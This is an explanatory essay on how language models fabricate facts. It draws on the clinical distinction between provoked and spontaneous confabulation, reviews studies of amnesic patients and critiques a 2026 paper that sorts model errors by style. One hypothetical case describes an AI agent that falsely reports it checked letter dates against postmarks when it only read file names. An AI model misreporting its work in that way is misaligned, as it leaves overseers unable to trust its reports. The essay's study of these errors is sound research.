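# Provoked and spontaneous fabrication in language models, and how to evaluate both

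## What fabrication is, and when a question can be said to provoke it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, such as answers to questions or summaries of documents, and increasingly carries out tasks on a user's computer. Such programs sometimes state falsehoods that look like facts, such as a precise birth date for a person whose birthday no source gives. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations, but some prefer fabrication, or confabulation, a medical word for a false memory that a patient reports with no intent to deceive.

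Clinicians divide confabulations into provoked ones, which a question draws out, and spontaneous ones, which the patient offers unasked. The terms go back to the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman in 1987. Language models make errors that resemble both kinds: wrong answers to questions, and wrong details that nobody asked for in longer texts. Whether the resemblance goes any deeper is unsettled, but the distinction matters in practice because a test made of questions will mostly catch wrong answers. The clinical terms also need to be adjusted before they apply to a program that writes only in reply to an input.

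### How fluent falsehoods arise

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set those probabilities by adjusting the model until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this writing isn't labeled true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model completing the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" when the date is absent from its training text. A date belongs there, and one date fits about as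 well as another, so the model produces a correctly spelled but arbitrary date.

The same group derives a lower bound on the error rate. In an idealised setting, where the facts are arbitrary and the training text contains no mistakes, a model that has completed only this first stage of training will get such facts wrong at least about as often as the share of them that occurs exactly once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays occur once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least about 20%. This is because the number of facts seen only once gives an estimate of how many the model has not seen at all. Later training lowers the error rate and can teach a model to reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing instead, since most give an admission of ignorance no more credit than a wrong guess.

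### What counts as a fabrication

A fabrication is a false or unsupported claim that a model states as fact with no sign of doubt. The claim has to be specific enough to check, like "She took her degree in 1893", so a vague statement like "She was a devoted scientist" doesn't qualify.

Whether a claim is false depends on what it is checked against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. The user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the passage but is correct about the real world. Liu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to specify the reference for every test. They classify claims as true, false or unknown, and count only the false ones as hallucinations.

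Fabrication, as defined above, is wider because it includes claims that nothing supports. This is useful because invented details about obscure people are often impossible to refute, since nobody kept the relevant records. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy for detecting model errors, likewise reserves the label "fact fabrication" for unverifiable content with no basis in real-world knowledge, and classifies contradictions of known facts separately. The drawback of the wider definition is that a claim can count as fabricated even if it is true by luck or rests on a document that the checker never found.

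The words "no sign of doubt" refer to the text, not the model's inner workings. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) also count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. A published hallucination rate may therefore include many replies that are not fabrications.

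Three kinds of statement sit close to fabrication and fall outside it.

Models sometimes repeat mistakes from their training text, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes as "garbage in, garbage out". If a county history misprints a birth year and the model reproduces it, the model has invented nothing. The difference is hard to see from outside, because a bare answer doesn't show where it came from. Asking the question several times helps a little. The researchers asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. One bad source would more likely have produced the same wrong date each time. Consistent answers don't rule out fabrication, though, since a model may also settle on an invented date and repeat it.

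A guess presented as a guess, such as "perhaps around 1870", is not a fabrication either, because the reader knows to check it. Liu and colleagues treat "X is likely true" and "X is true" as different claims, so anyone who breaks a text into claims must keep the hedges attached. Kalai and colleagues add less obvious signals of uncertainty, such as leaving out a detail or asking a question back. A standing notice in a chat window that the program can make mistakes should not count, because it isn't attached to a particular claim and would excuse any fabrication.

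The last is fiction on request. A user who asks for a ghost story wants made-up events, and both Kalai and colleagues and *HAD* exempt such fiction. The exemption covers only what the user asked the model to make up. A novelist who has a model write a scene set in a real museum, and then asks what year the museum opened, wants the real year.

### If every output follows a prompt

The clinical definition of spontaneous confabulation has to be adapted for chatbots. StatPearls, a medical reference work, describes spontaneous confabulations as arising without an external trigger, and gives the example of a patient who volunteers false information at the dinner table. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes them as "independent from any external stimulus". No chatbot can meet that condition, because a chatbot writes only when a person or another program has sent it some text. Read literally,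 the clinical definition makes every chatbot fabrication provoked, so it can't be used to tell the two kinds apart.

Some definitions of hallucination assume that the model is answering a question, so they don't clearly cover a false detail that doesn't answer one. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes nonfactual content created "in response to a user's question", and OpenAI describes a model confidently generating "an answer that isn't true".

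The literal reading can apply when a model is given an empty prompt. The mathematics in Kalai and colleagues covers this as a special case, and a model that has completed only its first stage of training will produce text, including falsehoods, without any input. But hardly anyone uses a chatbot that way, so we can infer little from this case about the errors people encounter.

A better reply is that patients also have possible cues around them. The man at the dinner table has food in front of him, and company, and talk. In *Involuntary Autobiographical Memories in Schizophrenia*, patients with schizophrenia and healthy controls each reported 15 memories that had come to mind unbidden and identified what had triggered them. The two groups named about the same number of cues per memory, and places and people were more frequent triggers than words. Since an uninvited memory can still have a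 cause in the surroundings, "spontaneous" when applied to people can only sensibly mean that nobody asked.

That meaning applies readily to models. A fabrication is provoked if it answers a request for that particular piece of information, and spontaneous if the model volunteered the information without being asked for it. A model's fabrication can be spontaneous even though every output responds to a prompt, because many of the claims in an output give information the prompt did not request.

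The label "provoked" or "spontaneous" applies to each claim, not to the whole reply. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, and all three answered wrongly. Claude, Anthropic's model, named an investment fund and added that it was closed-end and traded on the New York Stock Exchange. The name is provoked because it answers the question, while the added details are spontaneous because nobody asked for them.

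"Prompt" has to cover everything the model receives as instruction, including earlier turns of the conversation and directions from the developer that the user never sees. If a museum has set up its chatbot to give dates for everyone it mentions, a false date is provoked even though the visitor asked for none. The definition sorts fabrications by the circumstances in which they appear, not by their causes, and the same mechanism could produce both kinds.

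### Degrees of elicitation

Many cases fall between a direct question and no request at all. Suppose the surviving record of Ida Renshaw, an imaginary botanist, shows only that she catalogued the mosses of Northumberland for a museum in Newcastle and that her list appeared in 1908. Nothing survives about her birth, schooling, family or death.

If a user asks "When was she born?" and the model doesn't know, it can honestly say so or give a guess labeled as one. If it invents a date instead, such as "14 March 1871", the fabrication is provoked because the question asked directly for that fact. If it also invents that she was the youngest of a clockmaker's six children, that fabrication is spontaneous, even though the prompt was a question, because the user didn't ask about her family.

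A user might instead ask in one prompt when and where she was born, where she studied, whom she married and when she died. The user has still requested each of these five facts, so a false answer about any of them is provoked. The pressure may differ, since a reply that admits ignorance five times gives the user little. Only an experiment can settle whether that leads models to invent more.

The prompt "Write a profile of her" calls for facts but doesn't specify which ones. The model has to choose the facts as well as state them, and it can leave out her birth without an obvious gap. Kalai and colleagues set such prompts aside for simplicity and use single factual questions as their examples. They note, however, that hallucinations often arise for prompts such as "Write a biography about..." and that it would be natural in those cases to consider how many errors a response contains.

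Further down the scale, the user has no factual aim. The museum wants a two-minute speech thanking its volunteers and mentioning Renshaw, whose mosses began the collection. The model writes that she crossed the moors every Sunday in her brother's boots, a detail it invented without being asked. The fiction exemption does not obviously apply, because the audience would take the story as true. The case would be less clear if the user had asked for "a bit of colour".

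The last case concerns an agent, a model set up to carry out a task in steps by opening files and running programs. The museum asks it to sort 212 of Renshaw's scanned letters into folders by year. When it finishes, it adds a note saying that it checked each date against the postmark, but the log of its actions shows that it read only the file names. The log is the reference for truth here. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the truth of a claim can depend on what an agent has already done. Nobody requested the note, so the false statement is spontaneous. If the instructions had included "tell me how you checked the dates", the same statement would be provoked.

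The speech and the agent's note are equally unrequested, but the speech is about the world and the note is about the model's own work. Length also changes along the scale. A profile has room for far more false claims than a one-line answer, so a fair comparison must account for length.

### Marking a short profile

Suppose a user writes: "Write a short profile of the botanist Ida Renshaw, and say where she studied." The model replies:

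> Ida Renshaw was born on 14 March 1871 in Hexham. She studied at Bedford College, London, and later catalogued the mosses of Northumberland for a museum in Newcastle, labelling every specimen in green ink. Her list appeared in 1908. She probably died in the late 1930s.

| Claim | In the record? | Did the prompt ask for it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied at Bedford College | No | Yes, explicitly | Provoked fabrication |
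| Born in 1871 | No | Not in words, but the genre all but demands it | Borderline |
| Born on 14 March | No | No; a profile can manage with the year | Spontaneous fabrication, close to the line |
| Born in Hexham | No | Not in words, though profiles often include it | Borderline |
| Catalogued mosses for the museum | Yes | Only as part of the general subject | Supported |
| List appeared in 1908 | Yes | Only as part of the general subject | Supported |
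| Labelled specimens in green ink | No | No | Spontaneous fabrication |
| Probably died in the late 1930s | No | Not in words | Expressed guess |

The birth year is hard to classify. Biographies open with a birth so regularly that asking for a "profile" is rather like supplying a form with a blank marked "Born". If the user had pasted in such a form, the date would plainly be provoked. But a writer can leave the year out of a profile, and an honest one would have to for someone as obscure as Renshaw. A writer asked "When was she born?" would have to either give a year or admit to not knowing it.

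The strict rule, which counts only what the prompt names, classes the year as spontaneous, and two people applying it will mostly agree. But it risks filling the spontaneous class with claims that a template nearly forced the model to make. It is better to mark genre-demanded claims as a separate group, so that readers can see whether a result depends on how those claims are classified. It also helps to list the requested and expected facts from the prompt alone, before reading the reply, because every detail in a smooth paragraph looks as if it belonged. Clinicians face a similar difficulty. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, value the distinction between provoked and spontaneous confabulation but complain that a number of confabulations fit neither term.

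### Two other uses of "spontaneous"

Some researchers instead use "spontaneous" and "provoked" to describe how elaborate and confident a model's errors are. *The Character of Confabulation* calls long, assured, coherent inventions spontaneous and briefer wrong answers provoked, and it finds both among replies to trivia questions. By the definition above, all of those wrong answers are provoked, because the user asked for each one.

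In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, the neurologist Armin Schnider (2013) uses the term "behaviorally spontaneous confabulation" for cases in which patients act on their false ideas. One hospitalized patient, a retired psychiatrist, kept leaving therapy sessions because she believed she had patients to see. Another, a young lawyer, searched desperately for her files because she thought the court was expecting her.

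An unprompted fabrication need not be elaborate or lead to action. A patient can tell a false story at dinner without being asked and never act on it. A model can answer a direct question with a long, confident fabrication, while the unprompted detail of Renshaw's green ink is only three words long.

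## Patient studies of elicited and unprompted confabulation

Clinicians recognized two kinds of confabulation long before Kopelman gave them their present names. In 1901 the psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer described "momentary" confabulations, which cover a gap in the patient's memory and spare the patient some embarrassment. He distinguished them from a second kind, which *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (2023) links to dream-like ideas. He divided the two by why patients made things up and how strange the results were. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) point out in *Forms of confabulation* that a momentary confabulation could come with or without a question.

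N. Berlyne revised the scheme in 1972. *Confabulation: Bridge Between Neurology and Psychiatry*, in Psychiatric Times, reports that Berlyne thought momentary confabulations grow out of real memories of the patient's life and occur only in response to questions, while "fantastic" ones are grandiose and come unprovoked. This ties the content of a false memory to the way it comes up, so a patient who volunteers a mundane falsehood about lunch fits neither category, nor does one who claims to be an admiral when asked about his job.

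Kopelman's terms classify confabulations by how they are elicited, regardless of content, and later writers have also tried applying them to language models. In his 1987 study, he tested story recall in patients with Alzheimer's disease and patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1. He compared their errors with those of healthy people whose memories had weakened over a much longer wait, which tested whether false additions require a disease or only a faded memory. The patients' errors resembled the healthy people's, and Kopelman suggested that provoked confabulation may be "a normal response to a faulty memory". He attributed spontaneous confabulation to poorly working frontal lobes combined with amnesia (severe memory loss). The story test could not check this second explanation, because every error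 came in reply to a request to recall.

### Acting on a false memory

Other researchers thought spontaneous confabulation was only a more severe form of provoked confabulation. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, objected that several of these researchers had assumed their conclusion by defining spontaneous confabulation as spectacular or severe. Schnider and colleagues wanted a test that assumed nothing about severity.

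The study included 16 patients with amnesia at a hospital in Bern, from causes such as burst aneurysms, head injuries and strokes. None could recall more than four words of a memorized list after a delay, but they could all repeat at least five digits in a row, so they were able to pay attention to a task.

The researchers measured provoked confabulation by counting intrusions, which are words that a patient wrongly recalls as being on a memorized list. They used the California Verbal Learning Test, in which an examiner reads out a shopping list of 16 items five times and asks the patient to recall as many as possible after each reading and again later. A hundred healthy people averaged one intrusion over the whole test. Eleven of the 16 patients made more than the normal number.

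Schnider and colleagues didn't think anyone could count spontaneous confabulations in this way, because an examiner can never be sure that a false statement was unprompted. Merely watching over a patient might trigger one. They therefore settled for a yes-or-no criterion proposed by Berlyne, which was whether the patient had ever acted on a confabulation. A patient who announced a speech to parliament would qualify only after taking some step toward it, such as packing a suitcase. Six patients met the criterion, based on observations from examiners, doctors and nurses.

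Acting on a falsehood is good evidence of believing it, and a question alone rarely leads a patient to do something like pack a bag. But acting on a false story is different from telling it unprompted, and is a stricter criterion. A patient who volunteered false stories all day but never acted on them would have gone into the comparison group with the other amnesic patients.

Schnider and colleagues found a double dissociation, meaning that some people show disorder A without B while others show B without A. Two of the six spontaneous confabulators made no more intrusions than healthy people do, although all six should have made many if spontaneous confabulation were only the severe form of provoked confabulation. One of the two, a 58-year-old woman, walked out of a test session because she believed she had to watch her children on the terrace, though they were grown up. She made no intrusions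 and was usually astonished to hear that she had learned a list. Three other patients, who never acted on a false memory, made 19, 20 and 37 intrusions. The woman who made 37 was fully oriented and never confabulated in conversation. Most of her intrusions were items from other tests, some of which she had taken days earlier. As a group, the six spontaneous confabulators made about as many intrusions as the other ten patients, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of confabulation are separate disorders.

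That conclusion depends on using word-list recall to measure provoked confabulation. The 58-year-old confabulated freely in conversation about her plans for the day, and vividly explained how she had arranged the rooms she thought she had. A visitor who asked about her day would very probably have heard something false. She counts as free of provoked confabulation only because the researchers looked for it in list recall. Another patient, a 53-year-old woman, invented unrealistic activities only when people asked about her plans. She is close to a textbook case of provoked confabulation, yet her invented plans did not count toward her score.

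Unexpectedly, patients who made more intrusions also recalled more correct words after a delay (a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match) and did better at producing words on request (0.51). Schnider and colleagues suggested that these patients search their damaged memories more widely and so retrieve more words, both right and wrong. They did not think that a good memory causes intrusions, because healthy people would then make the most. On this view, provoked confabulation is a side effect of some patients trying harder to remember, which is fairly close to Kopelman's idea of a normal response.

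### The repeated picture task

Schnider and colleagues suspected that spontaneous confabulators keep their memories but lose track of which ones belong to the present. The idea came from one of the 16 patients, a woman who could store new information normally but could not tell when she had learned it. Asking amnesic patients for the order of events is a poor test, since they may not recall the events at all, so the researchers built a task in which this confusion causes a particular kind of mistake.

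In the first run, the patient sees 80 different line drawings, one at a time for two seconds each. Eight of them are each repeated five times, which adds 40 repetitions and brings the total to 120 presentations. For every drawing, the patient says whether it has already appeared in this run. A correct "yes" is a hit and a wrong "yes" is a false positive. Any drawing that looks familiar in this run is a repetition, so a patient with a working sense of familiarity can do well.

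An hour later the patient does a second run and is told to forget the first. The researchers now repeat eight different drawings, which had appeared only once in the first run, and the eight old targets appear once each. Familiarity is no longer enough, because the patient may know a picture from an hour ago. The score is the rise in false positives relative to hits:

(false positives in run 2 ÷ hits in run 2) − (false positives in run 1 ÷ hits in run 1)

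Dividing by hits adjusts for patients who recognize few items and for those who tend to say "yes" when unsure. For example, a patient with 36 hits and 4 false positives in the first run, then 32 hits and 16 false positives in the second, scores 0.50 minus 0.11, or 0.39. In later work, the same group found that healthy people and non-confabulating patients usually score below 0.3.

Five of the six spontaneous confabulators took both runs, and each scored higher than every other patient and every healthy person. The sixth, the woman whose case had suggested the idea, was no longer available, but she had failed an older test of which of two words she had learned first. The scores also matched the ward staff's impressions, with the three worst confabulators scoring highest and the one who barely qualified scoring close to the other amnesic patients. Intrusions were not significantly related to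 the score. The groups did not differ in the first run, where some spontaneous confabulators performed normally, so a failure to store new information can't be the explanation.

This is the study's best evidence for a distinct cause, because it doesn't rely on a contrast between two or three individuals. However, it concerns only the patients who act on false beliefs. The design doesn't show whether patients who volunteer falsehoods without acting on them would also confuse the two runs.

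### Who is Princess Lolita?

Bonhoeffer's idea that patients make things up to fill gaps still appeared in the psychiatrists' diagnostic manual of 1994. Testing it requires questions to which the patient certainly has no answer. Schnider and colleagues used non-existent-item questions, which ask about an invented person, place or thing, so the right response is "I don't know". Their questionnaire mixed 15 of these, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", "Where is Premont?" and "What is a water-cove?", with 15 genuine questions, such as "Who is Prince Charles?" and "What is a gazelle?". The examiner told patients only to answer as well as they could.

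Spontaneous confabulators answered an average of 3.2 of the 15 invented questions, other amnesic patients 1.1 and healthy people 0.8. The differences were not statistically significant, and the number of invented questions patients answered did not correlate with their number of intrusions. Schnider and colleagues concluded that neither kind of confabulation comes from an indiscriminate urge to fill gaps.

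Only five spontaneous confabulators took the questionnaire. Two of them answered none of the invented questions, while two others answered more than any healthy person did. The only other patient to exceed every healthy person was the woman with 37 intrusions. The spontaneous confabulators' average was four times that of the healthy group, but with so few people, this could reflect either no real difference or a real tendency in some patients. The results do rule out an indiscriminate tendency, in which all confabulators have to fill every gap they meet.

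### Four forms instead of two

Sixteen years later, Nahum and colleagues, including Schnider, tried a finer division into four forms on 29 amnesic patients. They kept intrusions as one form and separated them from momentary confabulations, which are false statements made in answer to questions or in conversation. In the third form, behaviorally spontaneous confabulation, patients act on their false ideas and are also disoriented. Of the ten patients who met that description, five kept trying to leave for work, one wanted to catch a plane, and one believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who visited him regularly. The fourth form, fantastic confabulation, covers nonsensical or impossible stories. Only one patient showed it, a 34-year-old man who said that soldiers had landed a helicopter in his garden to kill him because he was a spy.

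This division corrects the weakness in the 1996 measure because it counts false answers to questions separately from false words in list recall. Nahum and colleagues measured momentary confabulations with the neurologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba's questionnaire on the patient's life, recent activities, general knowledge and whereabouts. Healthy people normally give no confabulated answers to it, but all 19 patients who took it gave at least one.

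Intrusions were again separate from the other forms of confabulation. They did not correlate significantly with false answers to the questionnaire (0.22) or distinguish patients who acted on false beliefs from those who did not, and none of the memory, attention or reasoning tests predicted them. The link between intrusions and better recall found in 1996 did not reappear. Nahum and colleagues concluded that "provoked confabulation" is of little value as a label for a mechanism, because intrusions and false answers are both provoked but appear largely unrelated.

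The self-described spy affects these figures a good deal, because he gave the most false answers (21) but made only one intrusion. In the individual scores that Nahum and colleagues print, the correlation between intrusions and false answers is about 0.25, close to the one they report. Without him it is about 0.5, though that is still based on only 16 people. They also name three patients with the opposite pattern, many intrusions and few or no false answers, but two of the three never took Dalla Barba's questionnaire. Those two had only declined to explain invented people, places and words, as most patients do. The separation between false words and false answers is therefore less secure than the paper suggests.

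The strongest of several predictors of momentary confabulations was slowness at switching between tasks. Nahum and colleagues measured this by timing patients as they joined numbers in order and then as they alternated between numbers and letters. The extra time patients took on the alternating version accounted for 70% of the variation in false answers. Patients who gave more false answers also tended to confuse the two runs of the picture task more.

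They also answered more of the invented questions, with a correlation of 0.69. Nahum and colleagues took this as some support for gap-filling, which seems to contradict the 1996 result. Part of the explanation is that the older study compared the invented questions with intrusions and with acting on false beliefs, not with false answers in conversation. The correlation also depends heavily on the man with the spy stories, who answered five invented questions, more than anyone else. Without him, it falls to about 0.3. Dalla Barba's questionnaire gives a further reason for caution. Patients very rarely confabulated answers to its items that nobody could be expected to answer, but made things up much more readily about yesterday. Schnider later accepted that gap-filling accounts for some momentary confabulations but not for the kind patients act on, though he allowed that it might influence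 what those false ideas are about.

The picture task also distinguished the ten patients with behaviorally spontaneous confabulation, who acted on false beliefs, from the others, with average scores of 0.52 and 0.18. A second task distinguished them slightly better. Patients repeatedly saw the same two faces and had to predict which one would have a black disk on its nose. After four to six correct choices, the disk moved to the other face. When it didn't appear on the face they chose, patients should have switched. The ten who acted on false beliefs stuck with the old face in 74% of such cases, compared with 24% for the rest. Nahum and colleagues call the missing ability reality filtering, by which the brain normally sets aside memories and expectations that don't apply to the present. They connect it with the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes.

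A simple orientation test, with questions about the date, the place and the reason for being in hospital, correctly sorted 93% of patients into those who acted on confabulations and those who did not. However, disorientation was one of the criteria for placing patients in the first group. The result from the two filtering tasks doesn't have this problem. The disk task combined with delayed recall also classified 93% of patients correctly, although the researchers derived the classification rule from those same patients.

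Patients who acted on false beliefs gave more false answers on the questionnaire than those who did not, with averages of 10 and 5. When Nahum and colleagues removed the items about orientation, the averages fell to 4.3 and 1.7 and the difference was no longer significant. They treat acted-on confabulation as a special case of momentary confabulation that has its own cause, so the two categories overlap.

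### Asking the carers

Schnider's group scored provoked confabulation but recorded spontaneous confabulation only as present or absent. Clinical practice had the same imbalance. With Dalla Barba's battery and the later Provoked Confabulation Test, examiners ask patients questions, some of them unanswerable. They might show a picture of a doctor and ask which ward the doctor works on. For spontaneous confabulations, clinicians relied on the patient's history, as *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes.

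In 2015 a Dutch group introduced the Nijmegen–Venray Confabulation List, an observation scale on which carers rate behavior they see in daily life, outside any test. A nurse who knows the patient rates its 20 items from one to five in about ten minutes. Nine items concern spontaneous confabulation, such as how often the patient tells false stories unasked, announces visitors who never came or acts on a false belief. Three concern provoked confabulation: whether the patient answers correctly when asked about yesterday, whether the patient answers correctly when asked about weekend plans, and whether the patient admits to not remembering. The scale avoids the problem that Schnider and colleagues raised, because nobody has to prove that a particular remark had no trigger. However, the score records a carer's overall impression rather than a count of statements.

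In the first trial, with 52 patients, ratings on the nine spontaneous items agreed closely (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and ratings on the three provoked items agreed reasonably well (0.75). Different raters also gave similar scores, and the list separated patients with Korsakoff's syndrome from a comparison group. However, Heirene, John and Roderique-Davies (2018) note in *Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools*, a review of tests for the mental effects of heavy drinking, that the raters knew the patients' diagnoses. Confabulation is a well-known sign of Korsakoff's syndrome, so a nurse may have expected it and rated accordingly.

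Rensen, Oudman and colleagues (2021), in *Confabulations in Alcoholic Korsakoff's Syndrome*, ran a factor analysis on ratings of 252 patients to find groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. The three groups originally planned (spontaneous confabulation, provoked confabulation, and memory and orientation) fitted the ratings poorly. Four groups fitted better: provoked confabulation, spontaneous confabulation, the severity of spontaneous confabulation, and a distorted sense of reality. The researchers dropped the total score because no single factor lay behind all the items. They tested the four-group version on the same patients whose ratings had suggested it, which made a good fit more likely.

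Factor analysis shows which ratings go together, and items about answering questions may go together simply because they are about answering questions, so this result does not establish that the two kinds are distinct. The provoked group also came to include items on whether the patient knows the date and place, recognizes acquaintances and remembers names. Rensen, Oudman and colleagues deleted the item about admitting ignorance, which fitted badly. On the remaining items, carers mostly rate whether the patient gets things right. A patient who says "I have no idea" when asked about yesterday has not confabulated, yet may get much the same rating as one who invents a trip to the seaside.

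The same difficulty affects the largest comparison of the list with memory tests. Rensen, Oosterman and colleagues (2017), in *Intrusions and provoked and spontaneous confabulations on memory tests in Korsakoff's syndrome*, gave the word-list test to 51 patients with Korsakoff's syndrome whose carers had rated their confabulation on the original list. Intrusions did not correlate significantly with the ratings of either provoked (0.17) or spontaneous (0.15) confabulation. For intrusions unrelated to the shopping list, as opposed to plausible groceries, both correlations were 0.20, which was still not significant.

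Every patient whose carer reported spontaneous confabulation also had provoked confabulation, and seven had only the provoked kind. Patients with more provoked confabulation tended to have worse memories (a correlation of −0.37), while spontaneous confabulation had no significant relation to memory or to the tests of planning and attention. In 1996, by contrast, Schnider and colleagues had found more intrusions in patients who remembered more. Both results can be right, since intrusions are words in a test and the Dutch carers rated answers in daily life. But the Dutch correlation partly follows from how provoked confabulation was measured. If carers rate it by whether the patient answers correctly about yesterday, patients with poor memories will score high even if they invent nothing.

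### Two disorders or two degrees of one

If spontaneous confabulation is the severe end of a single disorder, everyone who has it should also have the provoked kind, while milder cases should have only the provoked kind. If the two kinds are separate disorders, some patients should have spontaneous confabulation alone. Some studies find such patients and others don't, depending on the measure they use.

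| Study | Measure of provoked confabulation | Measure of spontaneous confabulation | Patients with only the spontaneous kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnider and colleagues, 16 patients | False words in list recall | Ever acted on a false belief | Two of six |
| Nahum and colleagues, 27 patients with a list score | False words in list recall | Acted on false beliefs and disoriented | Several, including two with no more than one false word |
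| Nahum and colleagues, 19 patients with a questionnaire score | False answers to questions | Acted on false beliefs and disoriented | None, though one gave only a single false answer |
| Rensen, Oosterman and colleagues, 51 patients | Carers' ratings of answers | Carers' ratings of unprompted stories and acts | None |

Provoked and spontaneous confabulation seem to be two disorders when the provoked form is measured with a word list. When it is measured with questions, they look like one disorder in two degrees, or at least the spontaneous form seems hardly ever to occur without the provoked one. Questions are much closer to what Bonhoeffer, Berlyne and most clinicians have meant by provoked confabulation, so the 1996 double dissociation is weak evidence about prompted and unprompted falsehoods in general. It is fairly good evidence that errors in list recall are separate from living in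 a false present.

The absence of purely spontaneous cases is not decisive either. Someone who firmly believes she has small children at home will say so both when asked and unprompted, so we should expect this overlap even if her false belief has a cause that ordinary wrong answers lack. Results on the picture and disk tasks suggest that it does. Patients who act on false beliefs perform very differently on these tasks from other amnesic patients with equally poor recall, and a difference in severity alone would not obviously explain this. The case for a distinct disorder is thus strongest for patients who are confused about present reality. These studies did not test it for people who merely volunteer false details.

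Nahum and colleagues mention that clinicians have occasionally described patients who produce ordinary momentary confabulations with hardly any prompting. These cases complicate Kopelman's scheme because the confabulations are spontaneous by his wording but resemble the provoked kind in most other respects. They also help explain why Dalla Barba and La Corte find two terms too few. Dalla Barba and La Corte point out that confabulation follows damage to more than 20 areas of the brain, so the two labels are unlikely to correspond neatly to two sites of injury.

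The psychologists Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch propose that a single mechanism could explain both provoked and spontaneous confabulation. On their strategic-retrieval account, remembering involves searching for a memory and then checking whether what comes back is right. Confabulation occurs when a faulty memory comes to mind and the check fails. A question, or anything else that stirs a memory, could start the process. In support, Moscovitch and a colleague found in 1997 that confabulating patients added more false details than other patients when recalling personal and historical events. In 2006 Gilboa, Moscovitch and others found the same when patients who acted on their confabulations retold fairy tales and Bible stories.

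The reality-filter explanation doesn't easily account for the fairy-tale errors. A patient who gets the plot of a familiar tale wrong isn't confusing last year with today, so the problem must be broader than confusion about the present. Gilboa and colleagues proposed that confusion about time may be necessary for spontaneous confabulation but isn't enough to cause it. Nahum and colleagues replied that some patients with extreme reality confusion make no errors of general knowledge, and that in studies of patients with equally severe amnesia, ordinary tests of planning and self-control did not distinguish those who acted on false beliefs. Rensen, Oosterman and colleagues also found no link between such tests and spontaneous confabulation, but they doubt that standard tests measure the kind of checking Gilboa and Moscovitch describe. The two explanations are compatible, since setting aside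 an outdated memory could be one of the checks that fail.

Schnider and colleagues had only six spontaneous confabulators and Nahum and colleagues only ten, so adding or losing one or two patients could change several of the comparisons. The two studies also share a senior researcher and most of their methods, and ten of the 29 patients in the later one had already taken part in another study by the group. The Dutch samples are larger, but every patient in the 2017 and 2021 studies had Korsakoff's syndrome, and all 51 in the 2017 study confabulated. Those samples are therefore poorly suited to finding patients like the six spontaneous confabulators in Bern, none of whom had Korsakoff's syndrome.

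## Attempts to apply the clinical distinction to language models

The most direct attempt to sort a model's errors by Kopelman's terms is *The Character of Confabulation*, which appeared in 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The conference website lists no authors. The paper was probably presented at a workshop or side event, since its web address differs in form from those of the main-conference posters in Hugging Face's list of conference papers, *icml 2026*. The paper starts from a weakness of accuracy scores. A model that refuses two-thirds of the questions can have the same accuracy as one that confidently makes up two-thirds of its answers, although the fabricating model is far more likely to mislead people.

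### Sorting wrong answers by style

The paper takes three features from Kopelman's account (confident delivery, elaborate detail and failed self-monitoring) and defines a computable measure for each.

The paper uses token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, as a proxy for confident delivery. If two tokens each have a probability of one half, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.08 bits, and the paper would treat the model as more confident. An elaboration ratio is the proxy for how much story the model builds around its answer. The last measure is the gap between the model's reported confidence and its actual confidence. A model that reports 95% confidence when its actual confidence is 40% has a gap of 55 points, which suggests poor self-monitoring.

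Entropy is an awkward substitute for delivery because readers never see it. A model choosing among 30 equally likely birthdays has high entropy, but the sentence it writes sounds as certain as one about a date that appeared a thousand times in its training data.

The test used 200 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters that its developers trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one. The model answered trivia questions with known answers from the TriviaQA collection, both with reasoning switched on, so that it wrote out intermediate steps before its answer, and with reasoning switched off. The three measures together placed each response in one of six categories. On 50 responses that a person had also labeled, agreement between these categories and the person's labels was 0.71 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.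 If chance alone would produce a match a fifth of the time, that corresponds to about 38 matches out of 50.

With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question, got 17% right and confabulated on 66%. The paper classes 29% of the responses as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked. The model fabricated so often because it had stopped refusing, not because reasoning made its attempts less accurate. If every reply that wasn't a refusal was an attempt, about one attempt in ten was right without reasoning and one in six with it.

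By the trigger criterion, however, all of these confabulations were provoked. The paper keeps the features that Kopelman associated with spontaneous confabulation but drops the condition that defines it, much like the patient research that Schnider and colleagues objected to. The hand labels don't show that any of the confabulations were spontaneous, because they only test whether the measures match how a person sorted the confabulations by style.

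The style categories may still overlap with volunteered content, since elaborate answers probably contain more unrequested details than brief ones. Checking this would require a label for each claim, but the paper labels whole responses.

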